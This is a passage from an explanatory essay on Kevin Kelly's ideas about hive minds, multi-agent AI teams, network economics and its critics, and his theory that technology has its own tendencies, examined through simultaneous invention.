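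Contact does not always have this effect. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported online experiments with more than 1,300 people. When everyone had the same number of neighbours in the network and saw those neighbours' average guess, the group's estimate improved, because people who were far off revised more than people who were nearly right. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group's estimate moved towards that person's guess, whether or not it was accurate. These results are some of the best support for Kelly's preference for networks without a hub.

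In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues asked whether groups, like individuals, have a general intelligence, meaning that those who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over scarce resources. In their first study, of 40 groups of three, a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores. A group's score on this factor predicted how well it later played draughts against a computer (a correlation of 0.52) much better than its members' average intelligence did (0.19). Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse when a few people did most of the talking.

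Other researchers dispute the size of this effect. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported in 2017 that individual intelligence explained most of the differences between the groups they studied. In a larger analysis of 22 studies, published in 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues again found a general factor and concluded that how members worked together mattered more than how skilled they were. Both papers studied small groups whose members could talk to one another for an hour or more. The results provide little evidence about collaboration among millions of strangers, of which Wikipedia is the usual example.

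### The argument over Wikipedia

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped invent virtual reality, attacked the idea of the hive mind in his May 2006 essay "Digital Maoism". His Wikipedia entry kept calling him a film director, although he had made only one short experimental film, and when he corrected it someone changed it back. He mainly objected to the growing habit of treating an anonymous collective as wiser than the people in it. He found the hive mind mostly "stupid and boring", and complained that it removed the personal voice that lets a reader judge a text. He still thought collectives were useful for questions with a simple, checkable answer, such as a price, as long as individuals set the question and controlled the quality of the information.

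The website Edge published replies to Lanier. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, denied that he or any prominent contributor believed in an all-wise collective. The writer Clay Shirky argued that Lanier had attacked a slogan, since Wikipedia was a community with many rules for handling proposed edits. Both defended Wikipedia by conceding that it was not much like a hive.

Kelly's own view was unsettled. In *The World Question Center 2008*, Kelly (2008) says that Wikipedia changed his mind. He had been certain that an encyclopedia anyone could edit would fill with rubbish, but restoring a damaged article was easier than damaging one, so good articles lasted. He described Wikipedia's bureaucracy as so small it was almost invisible.

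In February of the same year he stressed the bureaucracy instead. *The Bottom is Not Enough*, an essay on his blog The Technium, argues that Wikipedia has an elite at its centre and owes its quick success to that elite. Wales could ban a persistent vandal on his editors' advice, which saved years of work on rules to stop vandals automatically. Kelly argues that evolution needs millions of years to achieve much because it works by death, which conveys only one bit of information. He thinks people are too impatient to wait that long, so they should add a small amount of editing and expertise. He compares these to vitamins, which a body needs only in traces.

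This is a real revision, though Kelly says he had always held a "nuanced view", and *Out of Control* does recommend mixing clockwork and swarm. Dron (2008), in *Kevin Kelly -- The Bottom is Not Enough*, went further and doubted that anyone had ever seen a pure hive mind, since even Google's search results combine links that people make with a formula that engineers wrote.

Speed is one reason for control from the top, and disagreement is another. The audience in the submarine was divided, not slow. Vandals and editors want different encyclopedias, and more time alone would not make the editors win.

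Figures from the time support both halves of Kelly's mixture. Wales found that 524 people, or 0.7 per cent of users, made over half of Wikipedia's edits. The programmer Aaron Swartz then counted who had written the surviving text in a few articles, and found that occasional visitors had supplied most of it, while the regulars mainly tidied and corrected it.

Kelly also correctly predicted that Wikipedia would add more and more structure. Aaron Halfaker and colleagues reported in 2013 that the number of active editors had been falling since 2007, partly because editors using stricter rules and semi-automatic tools rejected the work of well-meaning newcomers. Citizendium, a rival with expert editors that Kelly took as a hint of Wikipedia's future, never became more than a small site.

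### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can change how a group of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, is organised while keeping its members the same. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, and gave each team the same total amount of text to work with as a single agent.

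In an independent team, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without checking them. In a decentralised team, all the agents could debate with one another until they reached a consensus. In a centralised team, one agent divided up the work, checked the results and combined them. The table gives the percentage of tasks each arrangement completed, for three of the six task sets and on average over all six.

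| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Web research | Crafting in *Minecraft* | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 35 | 32 | 57 | 47 |
| Independent team | 55 | 21 | 17 | 37 |
| Decentralised team | 61 | 35 | 33 | 48 |
| Centralised team | 63 | 32 | 28 | 46 |

Teams did well at financial analysis because agents could study a company's official filings, news and operations separately. They did badly at crafting objects in the video game *Minecraft*, where each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe and another check an inventory they could all already see, which left less of the budget for the work. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks alone.

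Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed at 63 per cent of tasks and single agents at 53 per cent, a much smaller difference.

The study suggests that either a coordinator or a set of peers has to check the work. It doesn't show that a team needs a boss, since the decentralised team did slightly better on average than the centralised one. Independence alone didn't help, because nobody compared the answers, whereas a vote in Condorcet's sense would have compared them.

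Even a vote may add little when the agents run on similar models. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg reported in 2025 that, on one set of test questions, two language models gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. The more accurate models made especially similar errors.

Size is another problem for teams of AI agents. *Out of Control* quotes Craig Reynolds, who invented the simulated flock, as saying that flocks do not become "full" as birds join. Teams of agents apparently do, since a single agent needed about 7 turns per task, a decentralised team needed about 26, and Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of ten would need 157. A starling can ignore all but a few neighbours, however large the flock, but each agent in the decentralised teams had to deal with all the others.

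The study used models from 2025 and a tight budget. Teams can do more with a larger budget. Anthropic said in June 2025 that a team led by one of its models beat a single agent by 90 per cent on the company's own research tests, but that such teams used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat.

### A society of agents

Some researchers now expect groups of agents to be the main route to more powerful AI. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea that a single mind will improve itself until it surpasses everyone. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living together, such as language and writing. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the economy, so the system was in a sense cleverer than he was. They add that models that reason at length produce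 something like an argument between several people, and that encouraging this makes the models more accurate.

This is close to Kelly's global mind, but Evans and colleagues want people to design much more of it. They compare a society of agents to a courtroom, which works because the roles of "judge" and "jury" are well defined no matter who fills them. They also want AI systems with different values to check one another, as branches of a government do.

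In September 2026 two of them, with a Google colleague, made a similar case in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, written for Google's DeepMind Institute (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026). They suggest that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as versatile as a person, may arrive as a society of agents that can do more than any one model. Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, quotes in *Agent networks* their view that the intelligence of such a society will lie in the "rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms" that connect its members. Neely concludes that if the connections produce the ability, whoever designs them should answer for what the system does.

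The results on teams fit the claim that organisation matters, but they don't yet justify expecting societies of agents to outdo single agents in general. Adding agents lowered performance by 0.3 per cent on average across all tasks and team types.

Evidence from larger groups is poor. Evans and colleagues see Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, as an early glimpse of an agent society. *Autoreflection* (2026) calls Moltbook "a uniquely messy corpus". It also notes that some apparent agents on clawXiv, a separate site for papers by AI agents, could be people pretending. Where people can pose as agents, an observer cannot be sure what the agents did by themselves.

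At a talk in China on 22 September 2026, Kelly said that over the next five years 99 per cent of AI might never come into contact with people, according to Sina's *凯文·凯利：未来五年，99%的AI可能不会直接面对人类* (2026). Each person would deal with one or two chief agents, which would call on hundreds or thousands of others to negotiate, place orders and settle bills. He gave the example of his son and other AI engineers, who no longer write code themselves but manage six to ten agents at a time. He added that his predictions could be wrong.

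The general direction is plausible, since one request can already set off a long exchange between agents. But the arrangement is quite unlike the net without a centre that Kelly described in 1994, because a person gives the orders and a chief agent passes them down.

His boldest forecast was that within five years more money might flow through the agents' economy than through the human one. This could come true without meaning much, because the same money can change hands many times. Foreign exchange dealers already trade more than $9 trillion a day, much of it automatically, while the world produces about $0.3 trillion of goods and services a day.

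## Was the hive an argument for free markets?

Kelly's forecast of an economy run by AI agents extends an idea he set out in 1994. In a chapter of *Out of Control* on network economics, he applied the idea of the hive mind to companies and markets, and four years later he expanded the chapter into a book of business advice. Critics on the left read both books as a defence of free-market capitalism in biological language. They were partly right, because Kelly distrusts central planning and wants little government, but he also explains how a market with nobody in charge can end up dominated by one company.

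### From beehives to companies

One of Kelly's examples is the jeans maker Levi Strauss. Every night, cash registers in thousands of shops sent the day's sales to the company's computers, which ordered more dye from Germany or more denim from North Carolina within hours. *Out of Control* calls the result an "economic superorganism", borrowing Wheeler's word for the ant colony. The clothing company Benetton waited to dye its sweaters until its shops' sales showed which colours people wanted.

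In *Out of Control*, Kelly then imagines a company that is nothing but a network: Upstart Car, a manufacturer run by a dozen people in one room in Palo Alto. It pays about 100 workers directly, buys its engines in Singapore, and hires other firms to fix its robots and answer its phones. Large companies had traditionally done such jobs themselves, partly because checking and coordinating outsiders' work is expensive. Kelly concedes that researchers still found it cheaper to keep a job inside one company. He expected computer networks to reduce the difference in cost, and thought being able to drop a job quickly was worth the extra expense.

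*New Rules for the New Economy* (Kelly, 1997), published in *Wired* that September, listed twelve principles for prospering in this economy. Kelly's book of the same name (1998) reduced them to ten, beginning with "Embrace the Swarm". His best example is Cemex, a Mexican company that delivers ready-mixed concrete. In Guadalajara, fewer than 35 per cent of its loads arrived on time because of traffic and unprepared builders, and strict advance booking made matters worse. Cemex gave its drivers satellite positioning and let them arrange deliveries among themselves, so that the nearest free truck took each order. About 98 per cent of loads then arrived on time. A General Motors paint plant saved $1.5 million a year by having robots bid for the next car, so that one already loaded with red paint would take a red car.

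In each of these cases, the company distributed the decisions about a task but kept control of everything else. Cemex's drivers chose who would take the next load, but the company still set the price of concrete and the drivers' wages. The paint robots used something like a market, but the factory had a single owner. Kelly's examples don't show that power moved outwards along with the decisions, though he often writes as if it had.

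### Why the leader pulls ahead

Kelly took his main economic idea, increasing returns, from W. Brian Arthur, an economist at Stanford and the Santa Fe Institute. In textbook markets, returns diminish. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* gives the example of Norway, which has a limited number of good sites for hydroelectric dams. Once power companies have used the best ones, hydroelectricity becomes more expensive, so it shares the market with oil. Software is different because, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Diminished to Death* explains, high-tech companies spend most of their money on research, and their production costs do not rise as they sell more.

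Customers can add to the leader's advantage. Suppose two video formats, A and B, go on sale together. Half the customers prefer A by 10 points and half prefer B by 10. Each format also gains a point for every person who already owns it, because shops stock more tapes for it. While the formats are close, people buy the one they like. Once A is more than 10 customers ahead, even people who prefer B buy A, and B never recovers. If customers keep arriving in random order, one format will eventually get that far ahead. Even if 55 per cent of customers prefer B, A will win about one time in ten. Deneubourg's ants settled on one of two equal branches in much the same way.

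Arthur concluded that the winning technology might simply have been lucky. Kelly accepts this but notes that some famous losing technologies had real faults. Sony's Betamax tapes, for instance, recorded for less time than VHS tapes.

A *network effect* is the increasing return that arises when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Kelly compares a dairy with a telephone company. A dairy that grows from ten customers to eleven sells 10 per cent more milk. Ten telephone customers who all call one another every day make about 100 calls (10 × 10), and eleven make about 121, so one more customer brings in 21 per cent more revenue. This is Metcalfe's law, the engineer Bob Metcalfe's claim that a network's value grows with the square of its membership.

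The law overstates how fast a network's value grows, because nobody wants to phone everyone on it. In 2006 Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly proposed that value grows only as fast as the number of members multiplied by its logarithm. By that formula, a network of a million people that grows by 10 per cent gains about 10.8 per cent in value, compared with 21 per cent under the law.

Even so, one big network usually beats two small ones. If 60 people join one telephone network and 40 join another, the networks have 1,770 and 780 possible pairs of callers, or 2,550 in total. A single network of 100 has 4,950. For this reason, Kelly calls single sellers "actually desirable in a network economy". He thought they would keep prices low, and that the danger was a lack of innovation once their rivals had gone. His remedies were open systems, more intellectual property in the public domain,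 and released source code.

This argument for a single seller is incomplete because the 4,950 pairs come from connecting the people, however many companies do the connecting. If two telephone companies put each other's calls through, as the law in many countries requires, their customers get the full benefit and can still choose between them. Email works this way too. But a company that is ahead has little reason to open its network to rivals, so governments will often need to impose Kelly's remedies.

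### Hayek's prices

Kelly's economy without a centre resembles the one described by Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist and opponent of socialism. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Hayek argued that no planner could collect all the facts an economy depends on, because they are scattered among millions of people and keep changing. He argued that prices let people adjust to these facts without a planner. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know about the mine. *Friedrich Hayek’s Economy of Knowledge* highlights Hayek's remark on "how little the individual participants need to know". A scout bee also acts on a small part of what her colony knows.

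Kelly himself connected the hive to free markets. The philosophers Steven Best and Douglas Kellner, in *Kevin Kelly's Complexity Theory* (1999), trace his case against central economic management to Hayek. Kelly and Hayek also share a source in cybernetics. According to Lewis (2016), several scholars think it influenced Hayek from the late 1940s, although his essay on prices is slightly earlier. The likeness between Hayek's market and Kelly's hive is therefore weaker evidence for a general law than if the two men had developed their ideas independently.

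Unlike a bee's dance, a high price for tin both signals that tin is scarce and gives manufacturers a reason to use less. Scouts need no such incentive because they share the same fate. A market can coordinate people who care nothing for one another, which is a point in Hayek's favour, but it responds only to what people can pay for. A factory that pollutes a river pays nothing for the damage unless a law requires it to.

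Prices can also mislead buyers. The economist Samuel Bowles told the Santa Fe Institute that treating prices as information can lead to "bubbles and crashes". If buyers take a rising price as a sign that others know something, they buy too, which raises the price further. Unlike scout bees, which inspect a site before they dance for it, buyers in a bubble often don't examine what they are buying. Writing for VoxEU, Bowles and his colleagues accept much of Hayek's account of how markets work but deny that his free-market policies follow from it.

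Increasing returns make it harder still to accept both Hayek and Arthur, as Kelly does. If luck can lock in a worse product, a market can organise itself without producing a good result. The economist Paul Krugman, who commented on the article behind *New Rules*, had already warned popular writers on complexity that self-organisation is "not necessarily, or even presumptively, a good thing", in a passage quoted in Bactra Review's *The Self-Organizing Economy*.

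### The science and the mystery

Melanie Mitchell's review, *Out of Control*, criticised Kelly on scientific rather than political grounds. She enjoyed his reporting and shared his wonder at swarms, but objected that he treated "swarm logic" and "nonlinear causality" as different in kind from ordinary logic and causality, and wrote about "the Net" as a mystical object with a power beyond understanding. She restated one such passage in plain English as the claim that networks have many connected parts, are useful for computing and for modelling nature, and are generally hard to analyse mathematically. She added that science aims to find the mechanisms, and that Kelly's musings leave this aim out.

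Her criticism applies to his economics too. A reader who thinks a swarm works by magic can't tell when one will fail. Knowing that bees' dances fade, and that bees share an interest in the result, lets the reader ask whether a stock market has anything similar.

### Making capitalism look natural

Best and Kellner argue that Kelly's main mistake was to put a beehive and an economy in the same category. If both are vivisystems and obey the same laws, then capitalism looks like something that grew rather than something people made and could change. In their view, calling a society "self-organising" also implies that it is one self with one interest. This obscures the companies that bend markets to their advantage, the governments that rescue markets in a crisis, and the conflicts between owners and workers. Against Kelly's claim that no one is in control, they argue that particular corporations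 and people have a great deal of control, and that following his advice to let go would leave it in their hands.

They add that societies change through crises, discontent and political struggle, and that a biologist's "threshold" is a poor substitute for these. Barker quotes a related point that the Greek-born philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis made in 1989, that "the hive or herd are not societies". Unlike bees, which cannot meet to change the way they choose a nest, people can change the rules of their economy.

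Research on bees supports the main point of this criticism. A swarm manages without a leader largely because its scouts want the same thing. Cemex's drivers and shareholders both want the concrete to arrive on time, but they disagree about wages. Somebody has to settle that conflict, through bargaining, law or superior power.

Best and Kellner sometimes overstate their criticism of Kelly. They say he praises the "widespread reliance on economic values" in all walks of life, and Kirkus Reviews read the passage the same way. He does call this reliance the most important feature of the new global culture, but a few pages later he regrets that meaning and values are in short supply. He also says that networks are ideal for organised crime. Best and Kellner fairly complain that the chapters on the economy in *Out of Control* ignore monopoly, but *New Rules* discusses it at length.

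They also concede that complexity theory does not have to favour capitalism, since control from the bottom up could just as well mean direct democracy, which they would prefer. They object that Kelly, who wants workers to make more of the decisions, stops short of direct democracy by keeping managers to lead them.

### Managers and protocols

Fred Turner, a media historian at Stanford, asked who found the hive useful. *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) follows the people around Stewart Brand from the communes of the 1960s to the boardrooms of the 1990s. They had hoped that shared tools and information would let people live together without politics or bosses. By the 1990s, many executives wanted to describe their companies in similar terms, as flexible networks of independent people. Brand co-founded a consultancy, Global Business Network, that brought the two groups together. Kelly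 belonged to its circle, and he thanks Peter Schwartz, another founder, for reading the manuscript of *New Rules*.

On Turner's account, the hive made a particular way of working look natural and liberating. It suited people with savings, skills and contacts, who could move from project to project, but its flexibility left others less secure. Turner's history shows why the idea appealed to managers, but it doesn't settle whether the idea is true, and Cemex's on-time deliveries are some evidence for it.

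In *Protocol* (2004), the media theorist Alexander Galloway argues that networks have a form of control built in. A protocol is a set of technical rules that a computer must follow to take part in a network. One group of protocols lets any computer on the internet exchange data with any other. Another arranges names such as "example.com" in a strict hierarchy. This is the directory whose servers Jon Postel redirected in 1998. The internet needs both groups, so it is decentralised and centralised at the same time.

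Galloway compares protocols to speed bumps. A town can slow its traffic with police and signs, which drivers may ignore, or it can build bumps, which make drivers want to slow down. The bumps work without anyone giving orders, but someone decided to put them there. Kelly partly agrees, writing in *New Rules* that technical networks are governed by "standards and codes" and that whoever owns a standard collects a disproportionate reward. He considers this an acceptable trade-off for rapid growth, whereas Galloway asks who writes the standards.

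### A socialism without a state

Kelly is not a consistent libertarian. *New Rules* warns that embracing the swarm does not mean "complete surrender to the bottom", and lists government as the form leadership takes in society. His rule is to let the network govern itself as far as possible and then "add government where needed". He doesn't say how to recognise the need or who should decide, so the rule allows almost any policy. In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, the historian Gilman (2026) repeats his earlier judgement that Kelly cares less about explicit political structures than about the networks underneath them.

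In 2009 Kelly surprised many of his readers with "The New Socialism", an essay in *Wired* about people who write Wikipedia and free software or share photographs online. They own their tools, work without pay towards a common goal, and give away what they make. Kelly thought it reasonable to call this socialism, though a kind that operates without a state and leaves people more freedom than older kinds did.

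The idea drew on the law professor Yochai Benkler, whose *The Wealth of Networks* describes "commons-based peer production", in which scattered individuals cooperate without market prices or managers' orders. This is good evidence that a swarm need not be a market, and it weakens the charge that Kelly could imagine no order except capitalism. The lawyer Lawrence Lessig, who had campaigned for free sharing, objected to the word "socialism" because, he said, it implies state coercion, and nobody forces people to edit Wikipedia.

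Neither label determines who owns the site where people share. A charity runs Wikipedia, but Yahoo owned the photograph site Flickr when Kelly wrote. Flickr's members used their own cameras and gave away their pictures, and Yahoo, which owned the servers, could sell advertising beside those pictures.

### Did power spread?

*New Rules* says in its final summary that "power flows away from the center". Networks have spread some abilities. Almost anyone with a phone can now publish a film to the world, which in 1998 required a broadcaster or a studio.

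Control over the networks, however, has become concentrated in a few companies. In 2024 a US court found that Google handled about 89 per cent of general internet searches in the United States in 2020. Meta reported in late 2025 that about 3.5 billion people used at least one of its apps every day. At about the same time, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had roughly 63 per cent of the world market for cloud computing, the rented machines on which much of the internet runs.

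Increasing returns explain part of this. Data from users' searches improves a search engine, and people join the social network their friends use. But the court also found that Google had paid $26.3 billion in 2021, mostly to phone makers and browser companies, to be the default search engine. It ruled that Google had broken the law to protect a monopoly. Best and Kellner would recognise this as an exercise of power, and it took a government to challenge it.

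Leading companies do fall, as Kelly expected, but concentration has changed less than the leaders have. Best and Kellner named five companies that controlled communication and information in 1999: Disney, General Electric, Westinghouse, Microsoft and IBM. Only Microsoft is among the largest platforms today. In November 2025 another US court rejected the government's claim that Meta held a monopoly, largely because of competition from TikTok and YouTube.

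*New Rules* makes a similar claim about ownership. Kelly predicted a "swarm capitalism" in which millions of small investors would own a little of everything, and reported that 44 per cent of American households held shares. He was right that ownership would spread, and by 2022 the figure was 58 per cent. But the richest tenth of households hold close to nine-tenths of the shares by value. He also expected companies to sell shares to the public straight from a desktop computer. Since then, the number of listed companies in the United States has fallen from around 7,000 to about 4,000.

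Kelly made two forecasts in the same book, and the more pessimistic one proved more accurate. In his chapter on increasing returns, he expects a few winners to collect most or all of the rewards. If success attracts more success, a network that begins with no centre can grow one.

### Who read him

Businesspeople were among Kelly's keenest readers. *Harvard Business Review* and *Fortune* both reviewed *Out of Control* in 1994, and a Plexus Institute summary presents it as lessons from nature for the leaders of complex organisations. The management writer Tom Peters says on Kelly's website, in *Over the long term, the future is decided by optimists*, that he had "prayed for a book-length version" of the *Wired* article. Years later, the business strategy book *The Network Imperative* opened its chapter *Networks Have Big Advantages* with Kelly's line on self-reinforcing success. Academic reviewers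 were less enthusiastic. Times Higher Education's *A 'soft' future of chipped lettuces* found *New Rules* full of jargon and its message "rarely clear".

Keanu Reeves has said that the directors of *The Matrix* (1999) had him read *Out of Control* before he opened the script. In the film, machines have escaped human control and farm people for energy, a much darker vision than Kelly's.

*Out of Control* found new readers in China 16 years after it first appeared. Kelly's list of coverage of the book includes a December 2010 *China Daily* article on the Chinese edition. That month, *Beijing News* named the book a candidate for its social science books of the year.

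## Does technology have tendencies of its own?

The swarms in *Out of Control* were particular systems, such as a hive, a market or a robot's set of reflexes. Sixteen years later, in *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) argued that all technology together forms one such system, with tendencies that nobody designed into it.

He calls this system the *technium*. Its parts depend on one another. A carpenter needs a saw to cut a hammer's handle, and a smith needs a hammer to make the saw's blade. Factories need electricity, power stations need fuel, and miners need machines from factories. Kelly also includes laws, novels and philosophical ideas, because they are useful products of minds and lead to further inventions.

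### What Kelly means by "wants"

Kelly uses "want" to mean a tendency, such as a bacterium's drift towards food. He does not think the technium is conscious or makes plans. His clearest example of such a want is PR2, a wheeled robot from the Californian company Willow Garage. When its batteries run low, it finds a socket and plugs itself in. If somebody stands in the way, it goes round the building to another socket. The robot wants electricity in Kelly's sense because it reaches the same end by whatever route is open.

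Willow Garage's engineers gave PR2 that goal, however. Kelly makes the bolder claim that the technium also has wants that people did not design, above all to keep itself going and to grow. He lists self-repair, self-defence, self-maintenance, self-improvement and control over one's own goals as signs of such independence, and concedes that no existing technology has them all. Some of his evidence is thin. Engineers can explain all but a small share of the errors in data on the world's networks, and Kelly writes that in the unexplained ones the technium is "whispering to itself", but the lack of a known cause does not show that the technium is acting on its own.

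The breadth of the term "technium" is also a problem. If it includes laws and social institutions, its tendencies may just be tendencies of people. In a 2023 interview, Noahpinion's *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*, Kelly called the technium's tendencies "independent of humans". To show that, he needs cases in which much the same technology appears regardless of who invents it or what they intend.

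### Structure, accident and choice

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along its own path and society has to follow. Kelly holds a partial version of it, in which three forces shape technology. The first is structure. Physics, chemistry and earlier inventions allow only a few designs that work, so those designs are bound to appear. The second is history, as accidents and old decisions narrow the options further. The third is people's choices about which inventions to use and how. Kelly argues that telephones were inevitable but the iPhone was not. He compares technology to a person growing up, who cannot avoid adolescence but need not become a delinquent.

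Kelly uses railway gauges to show how history shapes technology. English railway builders adopted the width of older tramways, 4 feet 8.5 inches, and emigrants carried it to America. Kelly adds that the space shuttle's booster rockets could not be much wider than the track because they travelled by rail. The rockets were actually about 12 feet across, but the history of the gauge still supports his point.

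Kelly finds the same three forces in biology, with natural selection in place of human choice. His evidence for structure is convergent evolution, in which separate lines of descent arrive at the same solution. The venomous sting, for example, has evolved at least twelve times, in animals as different as scorpions, snakes and the platypus. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life started again, it would turn out quite differently. Kelly thinks the details would differ but the broad forms would return.

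He cites an experiment by Richard Lenski, who grew populations of identical bacteria in separate flasks for tens of thousands of generations and found that they changed in similar ways. The same experiment gave Gould's side some support. In 2008 Lenski's group reported that one of the twelve populations had begun to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start. When they restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only from later samples, so it depended on some earlier change that the other populations lacked.

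Biology therefore supplies examples of both structure and accident. It can't tell Kelly how much of technology belongs to each.

### The telephone and other multiples

Kelly's best evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and six claimed to have put electric motors on railways. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 such "multiples". He argued that even a discovery made by one person would usually have become a multiple if rivals had not dropped their work when they heard that someone had finished.

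A good deal of evidence supports this. Kelly cites a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, of whom 46 per cent believed that others had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16 per cent three times or more. He also counts 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison. Even Albert Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson thought somebody else would have found relativity, though at least ten years later.

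These cases are strong evidence against the idea that an invention depends on one irreplaceable genius. They may not show that inventions are inevitable, because a list of multiples leaves out anything that only one person found or that nobody found.

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared the missing cases to a thousand ripe apples on a tree, with a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one at random. On average, exactly two people will reach for the same apple 184 times, three people 61 times and four people 15 times. Merton's list contained 179 pairs, 51 triples and 17 quadruples, which is close to these figures, but it had more cases with five or more discoverers than chance predicts.

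On the same calculation, 368 of the apples are each reached for by exactly one person, and another 368 by no one. Chance can produce about as many multiples as Merton found, even while more than half of all discoveries have a single author and over a third of the possible ones go unmade. Kelly reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton found this kind of pattern in 1,546 cases, and reasonably concludes that inventors are largely interchangeable. But the pattern does not mean that any particular discovery had to happen when it did. The next group of pickers may take an apple that the first group left, provided that it is ripe, so the model supports Kelly's view better over the long run.

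Shared knowledge makes inventions ready to be made. Kelly quotes Ogburn and Thomas's question, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Their argument depends mostly on the condition that the railroad and electric motors already exist.

The telephone shows how two people can arrive at the same invention without technology having a direction of its own. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. (Kelly says that both applied for a patent, but Gray filed a caveat, a notice that he was still working on an invention.) They had been working on the same problem. Telegraph companies wanted to send several messages along one wire at once, and both men were trying to do it by giving each message its own musical tone. A device that can send many tones is not far from one that can send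 a voice. Bell and Gray had also read much of the same science, could buy the same parts and hoped to sell to the same industry.

Kelly also uses the secrecy of the Second World War as a natural experiment. Six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States separately derived a formula for whether a nuclear chain reaction will keep going. But physicists had announced the splitting of the uranium atom in early 1939, before secrecy set in, so the teams began from the same published results.

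Kelly could reply that a shared stock of knowledge is what he means by the technium. He told Noahpinion that libraries, journals and existing technologies make it "a significant partner in invention". In that form, the claim is only that people tend to invent what their knowledge and their customers have put within reach. That is hard to dispute, but it is much weaker than the claim that technology has an agenda.

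### Blowguns, farming and copper

The prehistoric evidence is better, because oceans kept people from sharing what they knew. Hunters in the Amazon and in Borneo both used blowguns with padded, poisoned darts. They also shared an odd technique: they held the blowgun with both hands near the mouth, moved the far end in small circles, and blew as it crossed the target. Farming probably began independently in about six places. Similar bodies, materials and problems seem to lead people to similar solutions.

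Kelly goes further and says that technology follows one sequence everywhere. The archaeologist John Troeng listed 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared in Africa, western Eurasia and a region combining East Asia with Australia. Kelly compared the order in which they appeared and found a correlation of 0.93 across the three regions, or 0.85 when he added the Americas. He tells readers that anything above 0.5 is better than chance, which understates his result because chance gives a correlation of about zero.

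The larger problems weaken Kelly's argument. The list includes only innovations that all three regions had, so an innovation found in just one region cannot reduce the agreement between their sequences. Some steps in his sequence, such as stone blades, fire and sewing, are so old that the first Americans probably arrived with them. If each region's list runs from very old to fairly recent innovations, the orders will agree well even when many neighbouring items have swapped places.

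The order in which technologies appear also varies. People around the North American Great Lakes hammered copper into tools thousands of years before they made pots. This contradicts Kelly's claim that metalwork always follows pottery, an order he sees no reason for. The Incas ran a large empire with good roads but no wheeled vehicles. Some sequences are fixed because one tool requires another, as an axe requires a blade, while others are just common.

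### Trends and curves

Kelly infers what the technium "wants" from long trends. *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind* (Cooperman, 2023) lists several of them: technology becomes more complex, diverse, specialised and widespread, its parts depend more on one another, and it offers more freedom and beauty. It also moves towards sentience, by which Kelly means that perception and decision-making spread into ordinary objects. He expects the smallest bolt to contain as many decision-making circuits as a worm.

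Complexity and interdependence have certainly grown. The other trends are less steady. A smartphone is less specialised than the camera, map, torch and music player it replaced. A product that spreads everywhere can reduce diversity, as one would expect from the increasing returns Kelly himself describes in his books on the economy. Cooperman thinks Kelly's argument about beauty is the weakest.

Kelly's most precise example is Moore's law, the observation that chips halve in size and cost every 18 to 24 months. Gordon Moore, who noticed the pattern, and his colleague Carver Mead attributed it to economics and belief, because companies expected the improvement and so paid for it. Kelly asks why, if belief is enough, jet engines and steel have not improved at the same rate. Chips had an unusual physical advantage, since making transistors smaller also made them faster and cheaper and reduced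 their power use. This shows that money alone could not have produced the improvement, but it doesn't show that the improvement would have happened without money.

Another of Kelly's curves shows how such a trend can end. In 1953 the US Air Force plotted the speed of the fastest vehicles and found that the trend would reach orbital speed within four years. *Sputnik* went up in 1957, and Americans landed on the moon twelve years later, far sooner than most enthusiasts had expected. The chart Kelly prints continues upwards to starships at a tenth of the speed of light, but the human speed record that the crew of Apollo 10 set in 1969 still stood fifty years later. Going faster takes much more energy, and governments had lost interest in paying for it.

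### The Unabomber's argument

Kelly took part of his case for the technium from Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs before his arrest in 1996. In *The Unabomber Was Right*, published on The Technium, Kelly condemns the murders but accepts much of Kaczynski's description of technology as a single system that grows by its own logic. The title provoked people, and Boing Boing (2009) quoted more of the essay for commenters who had not read it.

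Kaczynski argued that technology takes away freedom in small steps. A new tool begins as an option, society reorganises itself around it, and then people can no longer do without it. He believed that reform only makes the system stronger, so it has to be destroyed. Kelly agrees that options can become obligations, and gives cars and vaccinations as examples, but he argues that each technology opens more options than it closes. He says this is why young people leave mountain villages for cities even though they know what they are giving up. In his view, Kaczynski had great freedom in his cabin, but only over very few things.

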